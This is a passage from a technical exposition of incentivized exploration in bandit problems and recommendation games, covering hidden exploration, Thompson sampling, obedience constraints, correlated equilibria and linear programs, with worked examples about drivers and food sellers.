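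With noise, the planner also needs a minimum amount of data before bad news can be strong enough to use. In the worked case, one slow trip lowers the main road's expected payoff to exactly 1/2, so the planner needs at least two slow trips. If the same mean of 2/3 rested on the equivalent of 30 past trips, 20 of them quick, the planner would need at least 11 new trips, even if all of them were slow.

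When there are more than two actions, the planner adds them one at a time, starting with the most promising. For each new action, it takes the next block of L × *k* agents, picks *k* of them at random to explore, and recommends the current best action to everyone else. An agent told to take action 3 might prefer action 1 or action 2, so action 3 must have some chance of looking better than both. The planner needs a fixed margin τ and probability ρ such that, given enough trials of the earlier actions, the new action leads every other action under consideration by more than τ with probability at least ρ. Blocks can then have a fixed length, of order 1/(τρ).

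The condition holds if the average payoffs are independent, each can lie anywhere in the same bounded interval, no two prior means are equal and individual payoffs are bounded. With *m* actions, this initial stage takes *k* + (*m* − 1)L*k* rounds. (The paper's theorem on performance gives *k* + L*k*, which is right only for two actions.)

### Running any bandit algorithm inside the blocks

Once it has these samples, the planner can use the same device to run any bandit algorithm. In each new block, it picks one round at random and recommends the action the algorithm selects. The algorithm receives only the payoff from that round. In the other rounds, the planner recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given all the data from earlier blocks. If the blocks are long enough, agents follow the recommendations whichever algorithm the planner uses. The proof covers the worst case,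 in which the algorithm selects an action exactly when the data favor another one.

The algorithm then runs just as it would if it controlled every choice, but L times more slowly. On average, agents who get the current best do at least as well as the one who gets the algorithm's selection, so a whole block loses at most L times what the algorithm loses in one round. If the algorithm's own regret after *t* rounds is R(*t*), the regret of the incentive-compatible version is at most

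L · R(t/L) + the loss from the initial stage.

For an algorithm with regret proportional to √*t*, the first term is √L times the algorithm's own regret. The growth rate is unchanged, but the factor √L does not shrink over time. It is 2.6 for blocks of seven and about 89 for blocks of 7,900.

In return, the planner has great freedom in choosing its algorithm. The algorithm can tailor recommendations to characteristics that both the planner and the agent can observe, such as a patient's age, or learn from written reviews as well as ratings. It can even search for the worst actions, which no agent would choose to investigate, so that a regulator can ban them.

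The same paper has a second method, which keeps trying all the remaining actions and eliminates any that do clearly worse than the others. Apart from a term for the initial stage, its regret is of order (*m*/Δ) log T, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best, and never worse than about √(*m*T log T). No algorithm can do much better, even one that chooses the agents' actions for them. The elimination stage requires only rough knowledge of the prior, but the initial stage can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions.

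### Thompson sampling after a head start

In the reduction, most agents serve only to hide one explorer. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, found that the planner can stop hiding explorers this way after enough initial trials, because agents will then follow recommendations from *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit algorithm. In each round, the planner draws a possible set of average payoffs from its posterior and recommends the action that is best in that draw. It thus recommends each action with the posterior probability that it is best.

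With independent actions, agents obey once the planner is certain to have at least N trials of each action by a date fixed in advance, where

N = C · log(1/δ) / ε².

Here ε is the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] over all pairs of actions, δ is the smallest prior probability of being best that any action has, and C is a constant that the paper does not specify.

If the planner knew every average payoff exactly, "take action *i*" would mean that *i* is the best action, and the agent would gain at least ε on average by obeying rather than switching to *j*. The real planner makes estimation errors, but these shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so obeying is worthwhile once they are small enough compared with ε. The logarithm accounts for the possibility that errors are unusually large in the rare cases where *i* is the best.

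The two roads from the worked case show how quickly this can happen. The table gives a driver's expected gain from following Thompson sampling's recommendation to take the side road.

| Trials of each road so far | Expected gain from obeying |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.167 |
| 1 | −0.042 |
| 2 | 0.025 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 |

Two trials of each road are enough for the planner to start Thompson sampling. The general formula, with ε = 1/12 and δ = 1/3, gives 158 times the unknown constant, so it can require far more trials than necessary. Hidden exploration completes the two trials of each road by the 21st driver, and the planner can use Thompson sampling from the 22nd on.

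Later drivers have no reason to refuse either. Sellke and Slivkins prove that if agents would obey Thompson sampling at some point, they would still obey it after another round of data, whatever algorithm chose the action in that round. A good result for an action raises both its expected payoff and the chance that the planner recommends it, so recommendations tend to become more valuable. The probability of recommending an action, averaged over all possible records, stays the same in every round, at 1/3 for the side road. If all actions have the same prior mean, agents are willing to obey from the first round, so Thompson sampling needs no initial data.

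The planner must not switch to Thompson sampling as soon as it has enough data, because the timing could reveal information about how good the actions are. Suppose the initial stage runs longer when action 2 is good, and never recommends action 2 during certain rounds. An agent told to take action 2 in one of those rounds would realize that Thompson sampling had already begun, conclude that action 2 was probably bad, and refuse.

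The number of trials needed per action grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, K, if every prior comes from a fixed finite list and the planner can explore all the actions. For *Beta* priors, the standard family for an unknown share of successes, it grows only with log K if no prior carries more weight than a fixed number of past trials. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a restaurant platform could pay for these trials by charging each new restaurant an entry fee.

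### What the initial trials cost

Sellke and Slivkins call the performance lost to the obedience constraints the *price of incentivizing exploration*. The planner incurs this loss in every block under the reduction, but only in the initial stage with Thompson sampling. After that stage, the planner incurs only the ordinary regret of a good bandit algorithm, of order √(KT). The loss therefore depends on how many rounds the initial stage takes.

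There is a simple lower limit. Suppose the planner must make sure that someone tries action 2 within T rounds, and let *n* be the number of agents who do. Adding up the obedience constraints for action 2 over all rounds gives E[*n*(μ₂ − μ₁)] ≥ 0. Even a planner who knew both averages from the start could do no better than recommend action 2 once if it is worse and T times if it is better. It follows that

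T ≥ E[max(μ₁ − μ₂, 0)] / E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0)].

For the two roads, this is (1/4)/(1/12) = 3 rounds. For two normal priors with equal spread and means three standard deviations apart, it is about 350 rounds, while hidden exploration needs a block of about 7,900 for a single trial.

Hidden exploration falls short because it uses only bad news about the favourite. Action 2 might also turn out to be excellent, and once someone had tried it, the planner could use that possibility to persuade later agents. The thresholds for fixed payoffs make use of this.

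Sellke and Slivkins's procedure, *exponential exploration*, does the same for noisy payoffs. The planner starts by exploring action 2 with a tiny probability. Agents accept this because there is a small chance that all the earlier actions paid nothing in their first few trials, which would be very bad news about those actions. In each later phase, if the planner has already explored action 2, it recommends the action when the results look good. Agents told to take action 2 therefore expect to gain, and the planner uses up this gain by exploring with a little more probability when it has not yet done so. The probability that exploration has taken place grows by a constant factor in each phase. At 10 per cent growth, it rises from one in a million to certainty in 145 phases.

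The advantage is greatest when the favourite is familiar and the alternative is new. A firm belief in the favourite makes hidden-exploration blocks exponentially long, however promising the alternative might be. If a belief's strength is measured as the number of past trials it is worth, then with two actions, Beta priors and means not too close to 0 or 1, the time exponential exploration takes grows exponentially with the strength of the weaker belief but only quadratically with the strength of the firmer one.

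If two actions have clearly different means and beliefs about each are as firm as M trials would make them, the planner needs at least 2^(cM) rounds under any procedure, for some constant *c* > 0. Sellke and Slivkins conclude that exploration takes this long because the beliefs are firm.

Adding more actions usually requires far fewer extra rounds, and a refined version of their procedure needs a number of rounds only proportional to K, provided every action has some chance of exceeding the highest prior mean. That condition fails if, for example, many established restaurants each have a prior mean of 0.6 and a newcomer can be worth at most 0.5. A diner told to try the newcomer could instead pick an established restaurant at random. The newcomer is the better choice only if a large share of the established restaurants are bad, and the probability of this falls exponentially as their number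 grows.

The proof for exponential exploration shows that a suitable recommendation rule exists for each phase, but gives an efficient way to compute it only in special cases, including Beta priors. The proof also assumes that the actions are independent. Under that assumption, and except for some degenerate priors, Sellke and Slivkins prove that an action is explorable exactly when it passes the two-action test from the previous section against every other action.

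### When actions share features

Independence is a poor assumption when actions resemble each other. A trial of one Thai restaurant is evidence about another, and a platform with a million restaurants cannot try them all. The usual model describes each action by a list of *d* numbers, its features. An action's average payoff is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights that are the same for all actions. The planner then has to learn *d* weights rather than a million payoffs.

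*Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) shows that Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible in this setting too. The initial trials have to be spread over all directions in feature space, so that no combination of weights remains poorly measured. If actions are at least ε apart, about *d*⁴/ε² well-spread trials are enough, even with exponentially many actions. The theorem covers weights drawn uniformly from a convex region around zero that is not too flat in any direction, and extends to normal priors centred on zero.

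With independent actions, if agents would obey Thompson sampling in one round, they would obey it in every later round. This can fail when actions share features. Sellke gives an example with two features in which agents obey in the first round but not in the second. The weights are independent with mean zero, and the actions have features (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1.8, 0.6). All three have the same prior mean, so the first agent obeys. Suppose the first agent took one of the first two actions, which reveals the first weight. If the planner then recommends (1, 0), that weight must be positive, or (−1, 0) would be better. But the second weight still has mean zero, so (1.8, 0.6) pays 1.8 times as much on average. If the first agent instead took the third action, the recommendation gives the second agent no reason to prefer either (1, 0) or (1.8, 0.6). Averaged over both cases, a second agent told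 to take (1, 0) does better with (1.8, 0.6).

Collecting the initial trials can also be prohibitively slow. Sellke constructs a set of actions with flat sides and sharp corners, where any incentive-compatible policy needs exponentially many rounds in *d* to be sure of exploring one of the features. Agents start with a good option that draws on all the other features and is worth about 1/8. The action that explores the last feature is worth almost nothing even at its best. It becomes attractive only if most of the other weights turn out badly together, which is exponentially unlikely. The policy still needs exponentially many rounds even if agents tolerate an expected loss of up to 1/20.

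The barrier disappears if the actions fill a ball. *Geometry Meets Incentives* gives a procedure for this case whose number of rounds grows only polynomially with *d*. On a ball, the best action points in the same direction as the expected weights, so a slight change in belief tilts it slightly, whereas a best action at a corner would stay the same.

The procedure turns this into a doubling scheme. The planner first pools past records so that every explored direction is worth zero on average over the pool. An agent who knows only that the record belongs to this pool expects to gain nothing from those directions and will accept a new one. These trials are rare, but they give the planner weak evidence, which it uses to tilt the next recommendation slightly towards the new direction. Several agents follow the tilted recommendation, and the planner uses their average payoff to judge whether the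 tilt helped. That information justifies a tilt at least twice as large, and the process repeats. If the first tilt is one part in a million, 20 doublings bring it to full size.

The prior has to leave some chance that each direction is good and some chance that it is bad, or the planner could not balance the pool at zero. The weights must also vary neither too little nor too much. The proven bound on the time needed grows with roughly the ninth power of *d*, so it removes the exponential barrier but does not give a practical estimate. If the planner continues with Thompson sampling, total regret is a fixed initial cost plus a term of order *d*√T. Agents then have to tolerate a small expected loss, because a ball contains other actions arbitrarily close to the recommended one. The method is expected to extend to other smooth shapes, but has been proved only for the ball.

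Some actions are combinations of parts, such as a route made up of road segments, and the planner observes how each part performed. Hu, Ngo, Slivkins and Wu showed in 2022 that Thompson sampling works here after enough trials of every part, but their methods typically took exponentially long to collect those trials. Sellke adapts exponential exploration to this setting. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the number of parts and inversely proportional to a measure of how persuasive the planner could be if it knew the quality of the parts. No matching lower bound is known yet, because the planner may have to explore the parts in an order that is not the fastest.

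### Choosing a procedure

If the planner can pay for the initial trials, or already has them from another source, it can use Thompson sampling immediately in all the settings above where agents follow its recommendations after enough initial trials. Otherwise, the choice of scheme depends mainly on how firm the agents' beliefs are and how the actions are related.

| Situation | Procedure | Main cost |
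|---|---|---|
| Independent actions with equal prior means | Thompson sampling from the first round | None beyond ordinary regret |
| A few independent actions, no firm beliefs | Hidden exploration, then Thompson sampling | One block per trial |
| Independent actions, one of them familiar and the rest new | Exponential exploration, then Thompson sampling | The recommendation rule may be hard to compute |
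| Related actions with no simple structure, or a planner with its own algorithm | Hidden exploration, then the reduction | Regret multiplied by about √L for good |
| Actions that fill a ball | Doubling, then Thompson sampling | A long initial stage; agents must tolerate a small loss |
| Actions at the corners of a flat-sided shape | Paid initial trials, then Thompson sampling | Without payment, possibly exponentially many rounds |

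In the worked case, a planner who kept using the reduction would give the bandit algorithm at most one driver in seven, while Thompson sampling can use every driver from the 22nd on. For independent actions, then, the reduction is worth using mainly when the planner needs something Thompson sampling does not offer, such as a search for the worst action.

The planner has to know the prior to calculate L or N, but if it is unsure of the agents' beliefs, it can choose a larger value and accept a slower start. Longer blocks than necessary only strengthen the agents' reason to obey, and extra initial trials do not harm Thompson sampling. Ramalingam and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared prior and so avoid the calculation.

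## Several agents in one round: writing and solving the obedience constraints

When several agents act in the same round and affect one another's payoffs, each must guess both how good the actions are and what the planner has told the others. The planner can sometimes use the second uncertainty to get agents to explore before it has learned anything.

### The recommendation game

Mansour and colleagues take a single round and treat it as a game of its own, which they call the *recommendation game*.

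1. The state θ, which settles all the payoffs, comes from a prior that everyone shares.
2. The planner sees its signal *s*, which is empty in the first round.
3. The planner's policy turns the signal into a *joint action*, a list with one action for each agent, possibly with the help of a random draw. Each agent sees only their own part of the list.
4. The agents choose at the same time. If they take joint action *a*, agent *i* gets uᵢ(a; θ) and the planner gets a reward f(a; θ).

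As in the single-agent model, the agents know the prior and the policy but do not see the signal.

Suppose a market organizer advises two food sellers each morning on whether to set up in square A or square B. Different sellers come every day. Each seller's earnings depend on where the other goes.

| | Other seller in A | Other seller in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller in A** | 1 | 4 |
| **Seller in B** | 2 | 6 with probability 1/6, otherwise 0 (mean 1) |

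Nobody has ever seen two sellers in B. Together they might draw a crowd and earn 6 each, but more likely they would earn nothing. The outcome is the same every day, so one trial is enough to learn it.

### Obedience when others are also taking advice

Write a₋ᵢ for the actions the planner recommends to everyone except agent *i*. The obedience constraint is now

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ; θ) | agent *i* is told aᵢ] ≥ 0

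for every agent *i*, every action aᵢ that the policy sometimes recommends to that agent, and every alternative *b*. The expectation averages over the state and over the other agents' recommendations, on the assumption that the others obey. Being told aᵢ may change the agent's beliefs about both.

If the payoffs are certain, each agent is uncertain only about the other agents' actions, and the constraint becomes the definition of a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, gives traffic lights as an example. A driver who sees green goes because the cross traffic probably sees red. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player chooses independently, without a signal like the traffic light to coordinate them.

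*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) extended the idea to uncertain payoffs. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* is any rule for recommending actions that satisfies obedience, where the rule may depend on the state even if no player knows it. An incentive-compatible policy in the recommendation game is a Bayes correlated equilibrium in which the agents have no private information and the rule depends on the state only through the planner's signal. Fujii points out that several definitions of Bayes correlated equilibrium exist and are not equivalent. They differ in how they treat players' private information, so they agree when players have none.

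### Exploring with no information

On the first morning the organizer knows no more than the sellers do. A planner in this position with only one agent per round could not get anyone to explore, but here the organizer can, by drawing the day's joint action as follows.

| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3/7 |
| B | A | 3/7 |
| B | B | 1/7 |

A seller told to go to A can infer that the other seller is in B, so she obeys and earns 4. A seller told to go to B thinks the other is in A with probability (3/7)/(4/7) = 3/4 and in B with probability 1/4. Obeying earns her ¾ · 2 + ¼ · 1 = 1.75 on average, and switching to A also earns ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 4 = 1.75. The constraint holds with equality, so she goes to B.

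So both sellers set up in B one day in seven. This trial happens only because neither can see the other's recommendation. A seller who was sure the other was in B would go to A, which would then pay 4, while B would pay 1 on average.

No obedient policy can make the trial more likely. Let x(BA) be the probability that the organizer sends seller 1 to B and seller 2 to A, and define x(AB) and x(BB) in the same way. When seller 1 obeys a recommendation to go to B, he gains 1 if seller 2 is in A (2 rather than 1) and loses 3 if seller 2 is in B (1 rather than 4). Obedience therefore requires x(BA) ≥ 3x(BB) for seller 1 and x(AB) ≥ 3x(BB) for seller 2. The three probabilities add up to at least 7x(BB) and at most 1, so x(BB) is at most 1/7.

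Without the organizer, the sellers have three equilibria. In two of them, they split between the squares and nobody learns about the crowd. In the third, each independently picks A with probability 3/4, so they meet in B with probability 1/16, and each earns 1.75 on average. The organizer's draw more than doubles the chance of a trial, and each seller expects to earn about 2.71.

The trial is worth making if more than four days remain after it. Two sellers in B earn 2 between them on average, whereas a split earns 6, so a trial lowers expected earnings that day by 4. With probability 1/6 it reveals that two sellers in B can earn 12 together. The organizer can then send both to B openly from that point on, because each earns 6 there and would get only 4 by leaving. The expected gain is (1/6) · (12 − 6) = 1 for every later day. An organizer who repeats the draw each morning until the trial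 happens waits seven days on average.

When the chance of a trial is exactly 1/7, a seller told to go to B is indifferent. As with the thresholds for fixed payoffs, a little slack gives that seller a strict reason to obey, and here the organizer gives up little to provide it. If the organizer lowers the chance of a trial to 1/10 and raises each split to 9/20, a seller told to go to B gains 0.27 on average by obeying.

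Slack also protects the organizer against misjudging the sellers' beliefs. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) require route recommendations to satisfy the obedience constraints for every prior within some distance of the planner's own. They find that the lowest achievable cost never falls as that distance grows. In the market, a trial probability of 1/9 is low enough that sellers would obey even if they were certain no crowd would come.

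### The linear program

The market has so few joint actions that its best policy can be found by hand. In larger games the planner can solve a *linear program*, a problem in which both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the numbers x(a, s), the probability that the planner recommends joint action *a* when its signal is *s*. Let p(θ, s) be the prior probability that the state is θ and the signal is *s*. The planner maximizes its expected reward,

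Σ p(θ, s) · x(a, s) · f(a; θ), summed over all states, signals and joint actions,

subject to three sets of constraints.

- **Obedience.** For every agent *i*, every action aᵢ and every alternative *b*, Σ p(θ, s) · x(a, s) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ; θ)] ≥ 0, summed over all states, signals and actions a₋ᵢ of the other agents.
- **No negative probabilities.** x(a, s) ≥ 0 for every joint action and signal.
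- **Some recommendation is always made.** For every signal *s*, the numbers x(a, s) add up to 1 over all joint actions.

The first of these is the earlier obedience constraint multiplied by the probability that agent *i* is told aᵢ. Multiplying removes the division in Bayes's rule, which would otherwise make the constraint nonlinear. For the market's first morning, there is one (empty) signal and four unknowns. Setting f to 1 when both sellers are in B and 0 otherwise gives the answer 1/7.

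The program always has a solution. Averaging the payoffs over the prior gives an ordinary finite game, which has at least one Nash equilibrium. If the planner ignores its signal and recommends actions drawn from that equilibrium, no agent gains by disobeying, so this policy meets all the constraints. The set of policies that meet the constraints is closed and bounded, so one of them achieves the highest reward.

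Any mixture of obedient policies is also obedient. If the planner secretly tosses a coin to choose between two such policies, the agent does at least as well by obeying as by switching to *b* under either one, and therefore on average. Algebraically, a weighted average of two solutions to a linear inequality is also a solution. An obedient mixture can also include a policy that is not obedient on its own, and exploration in the market relies on this. Sending both sellers to B every day is not obedient, but mixing it with the two splits is obedient when it has a weight of one-seventh.

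The unknowns have to be probabilities of joint actions, because obedience depends on which recommendations are made together. Putting numbers into an example from Bergemann and Morris shows this. Two firms decide whether to invest, and a government that knows the state of the economy wants as much investment as possible. Good and bad states are equally likely. Investing earns 0.6 in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, and each firm loses another 0.1 if both invest. The government recommends investing in every good state. It can get each firm to invest in 50 per cent of bad states if it never recommends investing to both, but only 45 per cent if it always gives them the same advice. If each firm instead gains an extra 0.1 when both invest, identical advice is better, and each firm invests in 78 per cent of bad states.

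### What it costs to compute

Standard methods solve the program in time polynomial in the number of joint actions, signals and states. That is fast for the market, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty drivers choosing between two roads have 1,048,576 joint actions, and the program has a separate unknown for each joint action under each signal.

Symmetry often reduces the number of unknowns. If the drivers are interchangeable and the planner cares only about how many take each road, renaming the drivers turns one obedient policy into another with the same reward. The average of all these policies is also obedient, because it is a mixture of obedient policies. The planner therefore only needs to decide how many drivers to send down each road, and can then pick them at random. That leaves 21 unknowns per signal. *Algorithmic Information Design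 in Multi-Player Games* (2021) uses a similar observation to build an efficient algorithm for games in which each agent picks one resource and an agent's payoff depends only on the state, the resource, and how many others use it.

Without such structure, finding some obedient policy is much easier than finding a good one. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Sandholm, 2026) describes a method by Papadimitriou and Roughgarden that finds one correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, even when the full program is exponentially large. It works if expected payoffs are easy to compute when agents choose independently, but the planner cannot choose which equilibrium it finds. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman, 2015) shows that for many-player games with a compact description, it is NP-hard to find a correlated equilibrium whose total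 payoff is any better than the worst one's. The paper also gives an efficient method for finding approximately optimal equilibria in *aggregative* games, where the other players affect each player only through a summary of their actions.

### Why better information never hurts the planner

Exploration is useful because it gives the planner a more informative signal for later rounds. Mansour and colleagues prove that a more informative signal never lowers the reward the planner can achieve. They call signal S *at least as informative* as signal S′ if anyone who knows S would learn nothing more about the state from S′.

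In the proof, the better-informed planner imitates the worse-informed one. A planner who sees S = *s* can draw a simulated value of S′ from its distribution given S = *s*, then apply the best obedient policy for S′ to that value. Given S, the real S′ carries no further information about the state, so replacing it with a simulated one does not change how often each joint action occurs in each state. The obedience constraints and the expected reward depend only on those frequencies, so the imitation is obedient and achieves the same reward. The best obedient policy for S therefore achieves at least as much reward as the best one for S′.

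By the same argument, a planner with the better signal can recommend any joint action that it could recommend with the poorer one. So when the planner repeats the game over many rounds, learning about one joint action never prevents it from recommending another that it could recommend before.

In the market, an organizer who knows whether a crowd will come can send both sellers to B when one is coming and split them otherwise. This raises the expected total from 6 to (1/6) · 12 + (5/6) · 6 = 7. The highest probability with which the organizer can persuade both sellers to go to B also rises, from 1/7 to 1/3, because a recommendation to go to B may now mean that a crowd is coming.

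Giving the agents more information has the opposite effect, reducing what the planner can get them to do. If the sellers also know whether a crowd will come, the 1/3 falls to 7/27, or about 0.26, because the organizer must satisfy a separate obedience constraint in each case and can no longer use the good cases to make up for the bad ones. Bergemann and Morris prove in general that giving the players more information shrinks the set of outcomes a designer can bring about. The planner's advantage comes partly from commitment. Agents can rely on its promise to ignore what it knows, whereas an agent who knows that a square will be empty cannot credibly promise to act as if they didn't.

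### When agents settle on another equilibrium

The obedience constraints make following the advice an equilibrium, but they do not rule out other equilibria. In the market, suppose each seller expects the other to do the opposite of what the organizer recommends. A seller told to go to A then expects the other to be there, and prefers B. A seller told to go to B expects the other to be in B with probability 3/4, and so earns 3.25 on average in A against 1.25 in B. Disobeying is therefore also an equilibrium, and each seller strictly prefers it to being the only one who obeys. In this equilibrium, both sellers go to A one day in seven and never meet in B.

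The revelation principle guarantees only that bare recommendations can reproduce the equilibrium the planner wants. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that a planner facing uncertain payoffs can always restrict itself to bare recommendations only if it assumes that agents will play the equilibrium it prefers. A planner concerned that they might play a different equilibrium may do better by telling them more.

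Whitmeyer's proof uses a game in which each of two agents has a target action and one of two roles. An agent in the first role always prefers the target. An agent in the second role prefers it only if the other agent also takes theirs. If the planner names only the targets, neither agent knows which role they have, and both ignoring their targets is an equilibrium. If the planner also reveals the roles, the agent in the first role will take the target, so the other agent does too, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

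On the first morning, extra messages cannot remove the problem in the market. The organizer knows nothing about the crowd, so the sellers can always ignore its messages and settle on a split.

### Advice that leaves agents worse off

The reward f in the linear program need not be the agents' total payoff. Mansour and colleagues mention a planner who wants to raise the lowest payoff in the group, and another who wants to make the total as small as possible. Even a planner who cares only about the agents may want to hide information from them. In a variant of the investment example, each firm's investment benefits the other firm, but neither considers that benefit in its own decision. Bergemann and Morris note that a benevolent government may then conceal some bad news so that both invest more.

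A single agent who follows the planner's recommendations expects a payoff at least as high as from any fixed action, whatever the planner's aims. In a game, this holds only given what the other agents do, which the planner also influences.

*The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) compares the worst advice that satisfies the obedience constraints with the worst Nash equilibrium. One of its examples has the following payoffs, with agent 1's listed first and the paper's small parameter set to 0.1.

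| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes up** | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 goes down** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 1 |

Up-left and down-right are both equilibria, with a total payoff of 1.1. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks either action with probability 1/2 and the total is 1. Now suppose a planner recommends up-left, up-right and down-right with probability 1/3 each. If agent 1 is told to go up, it thinks left and right are equally likely and expects 0.5 from either action. If it is told to go down, it knows that agent 2 will go right, so it gets 0.1 from obeying and 0 from going up. Agent 2's incentives are symmetric, so both agents obey. The expected total is (1.1 + 0 + 1.1)/3 = 0.73, which is 27 per cent below the worst equilibrium.

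The planner achieves this by making agent 2 go left less often. In the third equilibrium, agent 2 goes left half the time, which lets agent 1 earn 0.5. Under the advice, agent 2 goes left only a third of the time, and the most agent 1 can earn from any fixed action is 0.37, the same amount it earns by obeying.

When two agents have two actions each and no payoff is negative, their total payoff under obedient advice is always more than two-thirds of the total in the worst equilibrium. With three actions each, it can be close to zero as a fraction of that total. In the market, no obedient advice can reduce the sellers' total for the day below 3.5, the amount they earn in their worst equilibrium. The exploring policy yields 5.43.

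In traffic, the harm that obedient advice can do depends on how delay grows with the number of drivers. Bradonjić and colleagues study identical agents who each choose one of several identical resources. If the delay on a resource rises linearly with its number of users, obedient advice never causes more total delay than the worst equilibrium without advice. If the delay rises ever more steeply, the ratio of total delay under the worst obedient advice to total delay in that equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

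## Exploring every joint action that can be explored

The market organizer has only one unknown to learn, and one day with both sellers in square B reveals it. Most games have more unknowns. Trying one joint action may let the planner recommend another that agents would have refused before, but the planner can never get agents to take some joint actions. Mansour and colleagues give a procedure that tries every joint action that any incentive-compatible policy could get agents to take. After that, it does as well in each round as any such policy can.

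The procedure assumes finitely many possible states. In its basic form, payoffs are fixed, so one trial of a joint action reveals each agent's payoff from it.

### How the true state limits exploration

A joint action is *explorable* in a given state if some incentive-compatible policy recommends it with positive probability in some round when that state is true. Explorability depends on the state because the state determines what the planner has observed.

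Mansour and colleagues illustrate this with one agent per round and two actions, whose payoffs are R₁ and R₂. R₁ is 1/2 or 1, R₂ is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The prior means are 3/4 and 1/2, so the first agent takes action 1. If R₁ turns out to be 1/2, both actions have the same expected payoff and the planner can recommend action 2 to the second agent, but if R₁ is 1, it cannot. Pooling the two cases does not help, because any chance that R₁ is 1 raises the expected payoff of action 1 above 1/2.

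The third agent is easier to persuade. With probability 1/4, R₁ is 1/2 and the second agent has found that R₂ is 1, so a third agent told to take action 2 gains 1/2 by obeying. The planner can also recommend action 2 half the time when R₁ is 1, in order to explore it. An agent who obeys in that case loses 1/2 on average, but it can't tell the two cases apart, and its expected gain and expected loss are both 1/8. Action 2 is therefore explorable from the third round on, whatever R₁ is.

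If action 2 were certain to give a reward of 1/2, the restriction would be permanent because no result could raise the action's expected reward. The planner could then recommend it only when R₁ was 1/2.

This dependence on the state comes from exact ties. If the planner can give every agent a strict reason to obey their part of a joint action in some round, it can also recommend that joint action in any other state, with a small enough probability that the agents' expected gain still covers the loss. Ties are also fragile, because nobody would ever take action 2 in the example if agents insisted on gaining some minimum amount δ, however small.

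### Finding the policy with the widest support

The *support* of a policy is the set of joint actions it recommends with positive probability. To find out which joint actions it can explore next, the planner solves the linear program from the previous section once for each joint action and each possible record, maximizing the probability of recommending that joint action given that record. If the maximum is zero, no obedient policy can recommend that joint action given that record.

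The planner then averages all the policies it has found. The average is obedient because any mixture of obedient policies is obedient. It also has the widest possible support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every joint action that any obedient policy could recommend with the same record.

The organizer solves four programs on the market's first morning. It can recommend either split with certainty, and it can send both sellers to B with probability 1/7. It can also send both to A with probability 3/5 if it recommends each split with probability 1/5. Under that last scheme, a seller told to go to A expects to earn 1.75 in either square. Averaging the four solutions gives a probability of 57/140 to each split, 21/140 to both sellers in A, and 5/140 (1/28) to both in B.

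The organizer can do better than this average. It already knows that two sellers in A earn 1 each, so it doesn't need to try that again. If it drops this joint action and uses only the program for both in B, it returns to the earlier draw, with probabilities of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. The one trial it needs is then four times as likely each day.

These programs calculate what is explorable in each case but don't give a general rule. Sellke and Slivkins give an explicit test, but it covers only independent actions with one agent per round. The programs also work for related actions and for games.

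### A round for each joint action

An organizer who makes a fresh draw every morning has a 34 per cent chance of seeing no trial in the first seven days. The planner would rather finish every trial by a fixed date, so that it knows exactly what will be on record when it plans the next step.

Mansour and colleagues do this by reserving rounds. Let x(a) be the probability that the chosen policy recommends joint action *a*, given the planner's record, and let N be the number of joint actions with x(a) > 0.

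1. The planner takes a block of L rounds.
2. It picks N different rounds at random and dedicates one to each of the N joint actions.
3. In each of the other L − N rounds, it recommends *a* with probability q(a) = (L · x(a) − 1)/(L − N).

Any given round has a 1/L chance of being the one dedicated to *a*, and a chance of (L − N)/L of being dedicated to nothing. The total probability of recommending *a* in that round is therefore

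1/L + ((L − N)/L) · q(a) = x(a).

The numbers q(a) add up to 1, as they must, because the x(a) do. (The formula printed in the paper adds up to 1/L, so it needs this correction.)

For the market, a block of seven days works out as follows.

| Joint action | Dedicated days | Probability on each of the other four days | Overall probability on any one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 in A, seller 2 in B | 1 | (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2 | 1/7 + (4/7)(1/2) = 3/7 |
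| Seller 1 in B, seller 2 in A | 1 | (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Both in B | 1 | (1 − 1)/4 = 0 | 1/7 |

On the four remaining days, the organizer tosses a fair coin to choose between the two splits. A seller who arrives on the fifth day knows the date but not what happened on the first four days or where the dedicated days fall. For that seller, the chance that both sellers are being sent to B is 1/7, as it was under the simple daily draw. The obedience constraint is therefore unchanged, but the trial is now certain to happen within the week.

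Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, get the same probabilities by shuffling a list. In this example, the list has three copies of each split and one of both sellers in B, and the organizer works through it in random order. If the number of copies is not whole, they round it down and fill the leftover rounds at random. For instance, the averaged policy with all four joint actions needs 28 days, which gives 11 copies of each split, four of both sellers in A and one of both in B, plus one day drawn with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, in that order.

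The block must be long enough that no q(a) is negative, so L must be at least 1/x(a) for the least likely joint action in the support. The planner must also fix L before it sees its record, using the smallest positive probability over every record it might have. Otherwise, the timing of the phases could reveal what the planner had learned, as with an early switch to Thompson sampling.

During a block, the planner keeps using the record it had at the start of the block. Every round in the block therefore repeats the same obedient policy, and the proof of obedience requires nothing more.

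### Why no policy explores more

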